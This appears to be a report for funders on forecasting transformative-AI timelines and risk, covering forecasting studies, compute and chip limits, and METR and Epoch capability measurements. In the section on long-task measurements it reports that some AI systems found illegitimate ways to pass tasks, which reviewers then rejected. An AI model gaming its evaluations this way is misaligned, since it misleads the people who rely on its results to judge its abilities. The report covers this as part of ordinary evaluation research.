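The sceptics' answers explain why the gap between the two sides shrank so little. The median sceptic said such a finding would raise the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance. Even with that finding, the two sides would remain more than 20 points apart. Under the rule that limits large increases in a probability, someone who starts at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%.

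### What one good question is worth

The researchers also looked for the question whose answer each participant would learn most from. They scored every question as a percentage of what the person would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The median concerned participant's best question scored 5.3%, and the median sceptic's scored 9.5%.

In the study's worked example for the concerned group, a participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, as the martingale rule requires.

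The probability-weighted average of the two squared changes is 0.2 × 0.188² + 0.8 × 0.047², or about 0.0088. The participant's uncertainty before learning the answer is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, so learning the answer removes about 4.7% of it on average. This is close to the study's figure, which comes from a different formula.

The event in this example is quite strong evidence if it happens, because it is five times more probable in a world without a catastrophe than in a world with one. But it has only a 1 in 5 chance of happening, and the likelihood ratio if it doesn't is 1.3. If every question removed the same share of the remaining uncertainty, the participant would need answers to about 14 independent questions of this quality to halve their uncertainty.

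The choice of formula matters more for sceptics. In the study's worked example, someone who puts the risk at 1% would raise that to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. The study scores learning the outcome at about 9.5% of perfect information, because its formula treats a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% as important. By the squared measure, learning the outcome removes only 1.4% of the uncertainty. A funder who would spend differently at a risk of 3% than at 1% should prefer the study's measure, while one who would act only if the risk reached 20% would learn almost nothing useful from either outcome.

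These scores could be too high, because participants spent no more than ten minutes on most questions, and taking each person's highest score from more than 30 rough guesses tends to select one that was too high by chance. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the one with the highest group median scored only 2.4% for the concerned participants and 1.2% for the sceptics. The scores could also be too low, because a funder in 2030 will know the answers to all the questions, not just one. The researchers didn't ask how participants would react to combinations of events, so nobody knows how much they would learn from the full set.

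Some popular indicators scored zero for the median person in both groups. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Another was whether AI would write five published review articles and five of the most popular phone apps without help. Many participants said 4% growth would not be especially unusual, and some could not say whether growth caused by AI would be good or bad news.

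A different growth question was the most informative of all those the study tried for the concerned group, scoring 8.9%. The question was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in a year by 2070. The concerned participants gave that a 43% chance, compared with the sceptics' 2%. However, the question could stay open until its 2070 deadline, four decades after a funder might hope to decide.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot if people they trusted changed their minds. The sceptics' best question for 2030 was whether the median superforecaster in the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved. Relying on other people's views is sensible if those people will have seen evidence that the participants have not. It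 works less well for a group of foundations, because if they all wait for each other to react, none of them will have examined the evidence.

### People may misjudge their own reactions

The worked example assumes that participants know how they would respond to an event, but one pair of answers casts doubt on this. The researchers asked about "escalating warning shots", two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. In quick forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When participants spent about an hour on a more careful version of the question, the figure was 17%, lower than their estimate if it did not happen.

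Either reaction makes sense, because deaths caused by AI would show that AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into controlling it. Experts in a related study, described in Tegan, Jhrosenberg and colleagues' forum post on *Conditional Trees* (2024), thought extinction more than twice as likely after a different kind of warning shot. A reader, Will Aldred, raised the problem of these opposing effects in a comment on the post. One of the study's researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they might not have expected this kind of event to provoke a useful response.

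If a foundation's staff can't agree today whether a serious AI accident would call for more or less spending on urgent work, the accident alone will not settle the question. The concerned group reversed the direction of its answer after thinking for an hour instead of ten minutes, which took far less time than waiting until 2030 would.

### Why no single event would settle the argument

Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* that low scores were to be expected. They argue that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would reduce the disagreement much, because if such a question existed, those people would already disagree less.

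This is not true in general, and the full study contains a counterexample. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it does not. They disagree only because Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030 they will agree almost completely, whether or not the growth has happened.

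The concerned participants and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species. Few events before 2030 could test such differences.

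### Whether better questions would help

The questions may also have been poor. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find better ones by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, then named events that would substantially change the estimate. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or assuming an earlier event had happened. The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the interviews, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would change their minds.

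The study compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

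The gain looks large mostly because the starting point was very low. The best popular question scored 0.28% of perfect information. The best new question scored 6.3%, but it was about large-scale deaths from AI by 2050, followed by an ineffective response. The best new question with a 2030 deadline scored 3.6%. It was about whether AI systems would deprive many people in a country of basic rights or services, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. The next-best 2030 question, about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, scored 1.7%.

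The exact ratios are not reliable, because only eight people scored the questions and all of them were relatively sceptical about the risk. The method was also laborious, requiring more than 20 interviews. But the popular questions became popular because people found them interesting, and nobody had selected them for what their answers would reveal about something else. A funder who picks signposts from the AI news selects them in much the same way.

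### How much of this applies to dates

Both studies measured beliefs about catastrophe, but a funder deciding when to spend mostly needs beliefs about dates. To forecast whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, someone who expects transformative AI by 2035 must also judge whether the AI will pursue harmful goals and whether people will manage to stop it. A signpost that is strong evidence about the date can be weak evidence on those two questions.

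An invented example shows how large the difference could be. A funder gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it arrives by then and 10% if it does not, which makes 20% overall. A signpost then moves the chance of arrival by 2035 to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability, so the risk of catastrophe moves to 26% or 14%. The signpost has removed 36% of the uncertainty about whether transformative AI arrives by 2035, but only about 2% of the uncertainty about catastrophe. An indicator that scores 2% in these studies could therefore still be an excellent indicator of timelines.

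Some results fit this explanation. One popular question in *Conditional Trees* asked about machines reaching parity with human intelligence. Any timeline forecaster would learn a great deal from the answer, but the superforecasters scored it at 0.14%. In the adversarial collaboration, participants were unsure whether faster growth was good or bad news for human survival. It is much clearer which way faster growth should shift timeline forecasts, since growth caused by AI is more likely if transformative AI is near.

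The deadlines also differ. The years from 2023 to 2030 make up less than a tenth of the period from 2023 to 2100, so events in those years could reveal only part of what would decide the outcome. But they make up more than half of the period from 2023 to 2035, so anyone asking about arrival by 2035 should expect to learn a larger share of the answer by 2030, if only by seeing whether transformative AI has already arrived. The 5% figure is therefore probably too low an estimate of how much a funder would learn about timelines by waiting until 2030, though neither study shows by how much.

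Other lessons apply better to forecasts of dates. Strong evidence will usually be something that seemed unlikely beforehand. Scores on related benchmarks will rise together, as they did between 2022 and 2025. People with different views of how the world works will keep interpreting the same result differently. When AI passes a hard test, for example, someone who expects slow change can reasonably say the test left out the difficult part of the job.

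Unlike the two sides of the dispute about catastrophe, the two sides of the dispute about dates make very different predictions about the near future. Kokotajlo's group gave roughly even odds that its milestone would arrive before 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI decades later. Their definitions differ, but their disagreement looks more like Alice and Bob's than like that of the 22 participants of 2023. If AI meets Kokotajlo's definition in 2027, the panel will have to make its dates decades earlier. If it does not, Kokotajlo's group will have to move a large part of its probability to later years, while most of the panel will have little reason to change its mind because it expected this result.

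## Will the early 2030s settle the question?

If AI does not meet Kokotajlo's definition in 2027, a funder still won't know whether it will take five more years or fifty. Benjamin Todd, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expects the answer soon afterwards. His *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (first published in March 2025, updated in October 2026) argues that by about 2030 AI will either be sustaining its own progress or slowing down. He puts the "moment of truth" at 2028 to 2032.

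### The argument from inputs

Todd starts from the claim that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power and better algorithms. Epoch AI has estimated that about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models came from larger scale. The computing power used to train leading models has grown more than 4x a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of it about 3x as effective each year. Together, these increase what Todd calls effective compute 12x a year.

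He then argues that neither input can keep growing at this rate much past 2030. Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that could train a model in 2028 with 100 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. Each algorithmic discovery also makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an ever-larger research workforce.

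Progress continues or speeds up if AI revenue can fund the next round of training before the cost becomes unaffordable, and if AI also becomes useful for AI research before companies run out of people to hire. If either condition fails, progress slows and the annual probability of transformative AI arriving falls.

Slower growth in computing power would lower the annual probability of transformative AI. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of producing transformative AI if it has not already arrived. If computing power grows 3x a year, a tenfold increase takes about two years, and the annual probability is about 16%. If it grows 1.5x a year, a tenfold increase takes almost six years, and the annual probability is about 6%.

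The answer depends mainly on whether progress is driven by how fast the inputs grow or by how large they are. If breakthroughs depended only on the number of experiments each year, slower growth would not lower the annual probability of a breakthrough, because companies would still run more experiments in 2033 than in 2029. Todd's view that discoveries get harder implies that growth matters more. The record of AI training also supports this, since each tenfold increase in computing power has brought a fairly steady gain in test performance. But that record covers a period of rapid growth, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen after a slowdown.

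### Chips, electricity and researchers

Todd worries more about the supply of chips than about money. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all the leading AI chips, which already use about half of its most advanced capacity. Once they use all of it, AI chip output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon wafers, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines.

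Todd thinks ASML's output might limit growth in world chip production to 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow a little over 1.5x a year (1.2 × 1.3).

He estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. Simple arithmetic gives about the same range. Computing power growing 3x a year increases ninefold in two years, which would take almost five years at the slower rate. If algorithms kept improving at their present pace despite the slowdown, the combined gain from computing power and algorithms would take just under three years.

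Todd's source for the 20% figure is Dylan Patel, who runs a semiconductor research firm. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in March 2026 that ASML could make about 70 of its most advanced machines a year, and only a little over 100 by 2030 even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively. He said chipmakers already had 250 to 300 of these machines and would have about 700 by the end of the decade. Adding 100 machines to a stock of 600 increases it by about 17%, and newer machines process more wafers, so 20% is a reasonable estimate and might be slightly low.

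Electricity is a weaker limit. Todd expects AI chips to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would require 40% or more. Building that many power plants would take years, and regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay it. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, and companies could afford two or three times the current price.

Growth in the number of researchers will probably last a little longer. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000. Todd thinks the workforce can keep growing until the end of the decade, but that growth will probably slow in the early 2030s unless AI can replace researchers by then. If growth in computing power and the workforce both slowed dramatically, he thinks progress that would have taken two years could take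 five to seven.

Epoch AI has identified another limit, the length of training runs. Developers have lengthened their runs by about 1.4x a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips at once, but that would add to the demand for chips.

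### Whether the slowdown has already begun

Epoch AI's longer studies support the view that growth can continue until about 2030. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, 2024) examined power, chips, data and delays within the training process, and concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. *AI in 2030* also treats continued growth as likely, but lists several things that could change the trend, including investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research itself.

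More recent measurements suggest Todd's 3x a year is slightly high for the whole world. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity companies add each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The leading AI companies are increasing their computing power faster than the world supply is growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on computing is rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. These companies can outgrow the world supply by taking a larger share of it, because together with xAI they used only 20 to 30% of AI computing power in 2025. If world growth fell to 1.5x a year, the three could keep growing at 3x for about two years from their 2025 share. By then they would be using the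 entire supply, including the chips that Google now uses. A slowdown in chip production might therefore take a couple of years to affect the most advanced models.

Other projections also show growth slowing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* has world AI computing growing about 2.2x a year now and 1.25x a year by 2031. The forecast seems to count gigawatts of chips. If so, including a 30% yearly improvement in the chips would raise the 2031 figure to about 1.6x, close to Todd's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Europe 2031 relies on work by the AI Futures Project, which Todd also cites to support his estimate.

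### What Todd's three scenarios imply

Todd describes three scenarios. In the fast one, AI has transformative effects within the next few years. In the medium one, progress starts to slow around 2029, but AI is close enough that transformative systems still arrive before 2036. In the long one, AI becomes excellent at clearly defined tasks but can't do long, messy work, and the world looks fairly normal for decades. He gives the fast scenario 40%, the medium 30%, and everything else, including the long scenario, 30%. These odds assume no major pause, and he says they can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

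On these odds, the annual probability of transformative AI falls only gently at first. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, the annual probability averages about 15% until then. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, the medium scenario has a 50% chance, or about 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. Any steep fall would come after that, several years later than Todd's moment of truth.

If the annual probability of transformative AI arriving stayed at about 11% from 2030 onwards, a funder who waited until January 2033 would have a 58% chance of seeing it arrive before then. If it had not arrived, the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 would have fallen from 70% to about 29%. That drop could change many grants, but the funder would be about as uncertain as before about whether it would arrive by the end of 2035, since the variance, p(1 − p), is about 0.21 at both probabilities.

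Ord's view that waiting won't resolve the uncertainty fits these numbers better than Todd's own summary does. In the 58% of cases, only the arrival of transformative AI would settle the question, and by then slow projects would have lost most of their value. Earlier signs might have given some warning, but Todd doesn't say how much.

Ord expects the annual probability of arrival to rise during the early 2030s, when Todd expects it to fall. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, or about 4% a year. His 50% chance by 2038 implies 6 or 7% a year from then until 2038, and his annual probability drops below 2% only after that. He bases his distribution on the breadth of expert disagreement and does not model chips or researchers, so he could be underestimating the effect of a slowdown.

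But he has a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts of the 2030s. In Forethought he points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. By 2035 today's leading companies could have collapsed in a burst bubble, and China could have invaded Taiwan or overtaken the West in making chips. Any of these would change the input forecasts Todd relies on.

### A slowdown that is gradual or temporary

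Growth in computing power will probably taper, so there may be no clear moment when the funder learns the fast period is over. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one reason for the slowdown, which is that investors prefer to expand in steps and check the returns before paying for the next one, and larger steps take longer. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

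At the 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030. The longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. OpenAI had $15 billion of computing in 2025, so reaching $1 trillion in ten years still means growth of about 1.5x a year, before counting any improvement in the chips. That is a large slowdown, but a company growing at that rate would still have far more computing power in the late 2030s.

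Confirming that growth had slowed could also take years. After almost three years of quarterly data, Epoch could not tell whether growth had slowed further since 2024. A funder watching the same figures in 2031 might have the same difficulty.

High revenue could then lift some of the limits, but slowly. Patel calculates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion but depends on only about $1.2 billion of ASML's machines, so buyers could afford to pay far more for them. The machines need parts from thousands of suppliers, some of which rely on small numbers of specialised staff, and Patel says most of these firms don't yet believe demand will be as high as AI companies expect. If they changed their minds in 2029, factories that chipmakers began that year would open in 2033 or 2034. A funder who decided in 2032 that rapid growth was over could therefore be proved wrong within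 two years.

A new method could have a similar effect. Todd says researchers have found a new way of improving AI every year or two, such as training models to reason, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, about once a decade. If fundamental advances came at random at that rate, there would be a 63% chance of at least one in the ten years after 2032. They might become rarer as inputs grew more slowly, and not every advance would lead to transformative AI. But the long scenario requires that none of them solves the problem of long, messy work, which researchers are already trying to solve.

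### Why AI could arrive after the slowdown

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that the full automation of remote work will probably come after Todd's moment of truth. In April 2025 he gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and his median estimate was about 20 years away.

He doubts that AI can speed up its own development much by improving software alone. He argues that AI researchers' jobs are as messy as other people's, and that their experiments need computing power and data as well as ideas. He gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for several months without computing power more than doubling. The twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic in November 2026 is evidence against the more sceptical versions of this view, but it is far short of tenfold.

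Erdil also thinks AI will need enormous computing power just to do the work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but when he wrote they were less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on harder jobs. He therefore expects full automation around the time the world's AI chips can together do more computing than all human brains.

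Erdil assumes that each human brain does 10^15 calculations a second, which makes the total for all human brains about 10^25. Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10^21 a second at the end of 2024, less than a two-thousandth of that. If capacity grew 2.5x a year until the end of 2028 and 1.5x a year afterwards, it would match human brains in about 2039. Erdil's own 20-year calculation ends with ten times the computing power of human brains, which would take until about 2045 at the same growth rate.

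On this view, a slowdown delays transformative AI without making it unlikely, and the most probable years for its arrival are well after 2032. The dates are very rough because nobody knows how much computing a brain does, and a tenfold error would move the dates by almost six years. Chips from companies other than Nvidia would make them earlier.

Erdil expected AI revenue growth to slow, but it has sped up since he wrote. That makes a later date somewhat less likely, though his claim covered eight years of growth and fewer than two have passed. His point about computing power does not depend on revenue growth slowing.

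### When people slow AI on purpose

Todd's odds exclude a major pause, which funders need to take into account. Companies or governments might delay AI because they fear it, as OpenAI did when it temporarily paused some training in 2026. If such delays kept transformative AI from arriving by 2033, its absence would be much weaker evidence of how hard it is to build.

Suppose a funder thinks transformative AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. Without a pause, it has an 80% chance of arriving by 2033 if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. If it hasn't arrived by then, the probability that it is easy falls from 50% to 18%. If a long pause halves both chances of arrival and it hasn't arrived by 2033, the probability falls only to 39%. These figures are invented, but a pause would weaken the evidence from non-arrival with other numbers too.

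A pause could suggest that transformative AI is near, because governments are more likely to stop a technology that has started to frighten them. If chipmakers kept producing chips during the pause, developers would also have more computing power when they resumed training. The annual probability of transformative AI arriving could then be low during the pause and higher afterwards than it was before.

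A war over Taiwan would also delay AI without showing that it was hard to build. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. Todd thinks an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories, and that replacement factories in the United States could resume supplying chips within a couple of years. The funder should therefore treat a war differently from several years in which companies tripled their computing power and still failed to build transformative AI.

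### What a funder would know in 2032

If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2032, funders will know that the fast scenario was wrong. They will probably also know whether AI is doing most AI research and whether growth in computing power has slowed substantially. If that growth has slowed without a pause or a war, they should lower their estimate of the probability that transformative AI arrives in any given year.

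They would still not know the date. The invented example gives each tenfold increase in computing power a 30% chance of success. While computing power grows 3x a year, the median is about 4 years away and the 80% interval runs from less than 1 year to about 14. Once growth falls to 1.5x, the median is 11 years away and the interval is almost three times as wide, running from about 2 years to 37. In a forecast made in January 2033, the median would then be about 2044 and the interval would run from 2034 to 2069.

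The funder might be able to make a better decision even though the date is less certain than before. In the same example, a project that needs ten years to produce results has an 18% chance of finishing before transformative AI while growth is fast, and a 53% chance once growth has slowed. That is a strong reason to move money towards slower projects. If a pause had caused the slowdown, the funder would have to consider how long the pause would last, because a government could end it before the project finishes.

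## Which measurements of AI capability should change timeline beliefs?

A funder who does not want to wait until 2032 can watch what AI systems can do now. Testers and developers publish new measurements almost every week. Many are impressive but would be likely whether transformative AI was near or far off, so they should change timeline beliefs very little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. A capability trend that has lasted several years has a 90% chance of continuing for another year if transformative AI will arrive by 2035, and a 60% chance if it will not. The funder's probability then rises to 60% if the trend continues and falls to 20% if it breaks. A break in the trend is therefore a stronger reason to lengthen timelines than its continuation is to shorten them.

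### Time horizons

The best-known trend is the growth of AI time horizons, which METR measures using the method in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI system six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. In effect the curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

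A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. A system with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks come with full instructions and answers that a computer can check, and the people it times are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
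|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The measured doubling time of the horizon depends on the starting year and the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On the old tasks, it was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Most of the models were the same, so the change of tasks alone shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since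 2023 at about 129 days after that correction, with an error range of 104 to 158 days.

These rates lead to very different dates. Going from a work week to a work year of 2,000 hours takes between five and six doublings, which would take about three years at the pace measured since 2019 but less than a year and a half at the pace measured since 2024.

In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* treated METR's study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. At seven months per doubling, the one-hour horizon of early 2025 would have grown to about 7 hours by the time GPT-6 Astra came out. It seems to have reached about 40 hours, so anyone who relied on the seven-month trend in 2025 now has evidence that it was too slow, though only for the kind of tasks METR measured.

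### Why the longest readings are unreliable

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When a system solves most of the hardest tasks, the results don't show where it would start to fail.

Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even with a doubling every four months, going from 5 hours to 66 takes well over a year. Metavert also reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the systems had found illegitimate ways to pass.

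METR responded with longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from that update, but at third hand, through *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes both the figure and a doubling time of 3.6 months from The Information.

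### The gap between 50% and 80%

An employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time, so METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon was about three hours, while the 50% horizon was at or beyond the 16-hour limit. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

METR's curve implies that the length of task an AI system can complete, its time horizon, falls steeply as the required success rate rises. If the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon (an assumed round figure), a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 5 hours, a 90% horizon of an hour and a half, and a 99% horizon of less than three minutes. The last figure is only what the curve implies, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure 99% horizons and does not publish them. If horizons double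 every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would need about ten doublings, or three years, to reach a 40-hour work week. Timelines to AI that companies can leave unsupervised should therefore be longer than the 50% figures suggest.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected slower growth in task horizons than METR has ever measured. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The longest horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the experts expected it to double about every 20 months. If the eightfold gap applies to GPT-6 Astra, its horizon is already about five hours.

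AI will probably pass eight hours on this test well before 2030. That would be good evidence that the experts misjudged the test, and a funder should trust their later dates somewhat less. It would be weaker evidence about transformative AI, since people who expect slow change can accept that AI does well on tidy programming tasks.

The open-ended tasks that METR added in November separate the two views better. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results match what Todd's long scenario predicts, which is that AI will be excellent at clearly defined work and poor at the rest. That scenario would become much less likely if METR's staff began to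 use AI-designed evaluations, whereas another doubling of the time horizon would hardly change its likelihood.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

A single test can compare AI systems only while their scores fall between zero and full marks, and Epoch AI notes that this period has become very short. Its Capabilities Index links tests through the models they have in common. If an easy test has scores for an old model and a newer one, and a hard test has scores for the newer one and the latest one, all three models can go on the same scale. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together.

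Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch estimates that scores have risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a two-point lead represents less than two months of progress.

The index should not count as evidence separate from METR's horizons. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points on the index have corresponded to roughly one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to what METR finds.

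It is more useful for showing whether progress in general has sped up. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but none on a fourth, WeirdML V2. Computers can check the answers in programming and mathematics, so these fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Faster progress in fields where computers can't check the answers would be a better reason to shorten timelines.

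No score on the index corresponds to transformative AI. On the current trend, the best model will pass 190 in 2028, but nobody knows what a model with that score could do.

### What a hard test can show

The best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to 25% during the first ten months of 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and that Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart.

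The surprisingly fast rise in Tier 4 scores justified some change in beliefs. But research mathematics with definite answers is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, so AI could have mastered it long before most other work. A funder who in July 2025 had made passing Tier 4 a trigger for urgent spending, assuming that any AI able to do so must be close to transformative, might therefore have acted too early.

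The model that passed the test had uneven abilities. Jaeho Lee's breakdown gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI's next version was also uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Models now get nearly full marks on Tier 4, so the test can't show any further progress.

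### What a scaling result would have to show

A model trained with far more computing power will probably be better than the last one whether or not transformative AI is near. Its performance should change timeline beliefs only if it is much better or worse than people had predicted for that amount of computing power. The computing power used in training usually grows about 4x a year, so a developer who uses ten times as much in one step gets 20 months of growth at once. A model 20 months ahead of the trend should then be expected, and the next one may disappoint.

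Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raised the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview reflected an unusually large rise in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR later said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration over the year to October 2026. That makes Todd's explanation less likely, at least for the year as a whole.

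Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that a big expansion of reinforcement learning might bring 50% horizons of eight hours by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he noted that developers had made this expansion and done several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but without any very large jumps. Horizons had grown perhaps 50% faster than before. Because he had described the larger effect in advance, the smaller gain was evidence against it.

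*METR Time Horizons* makes a similar prediction that is still open. It attributes the fast trend to developers spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 once that share is large. If Faisal's estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time is right, the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. If horizons kept doubling this fast throughout 2027, funders would have a better reason to shorten their timelines than another record score.

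### How much of AI research AI is doing

AI that sped up its own development could accelerate every other trend, so its share of that work deserves a separate signpost. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Todd extrapolated from this data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps speeding up the development of better AI).

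A rising share of work led by AI is weak evidence of faster research until the share is very high. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). It would go five times as fast at 80% and twenty times as fast at 95%. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work.

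The pace of progress is a more direct measure. Anthropic has set itself a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and its August 2026 risk report found no sustained doubling in pace. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes how Anthropic then let METR check this. METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given other sources of uncertainty, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

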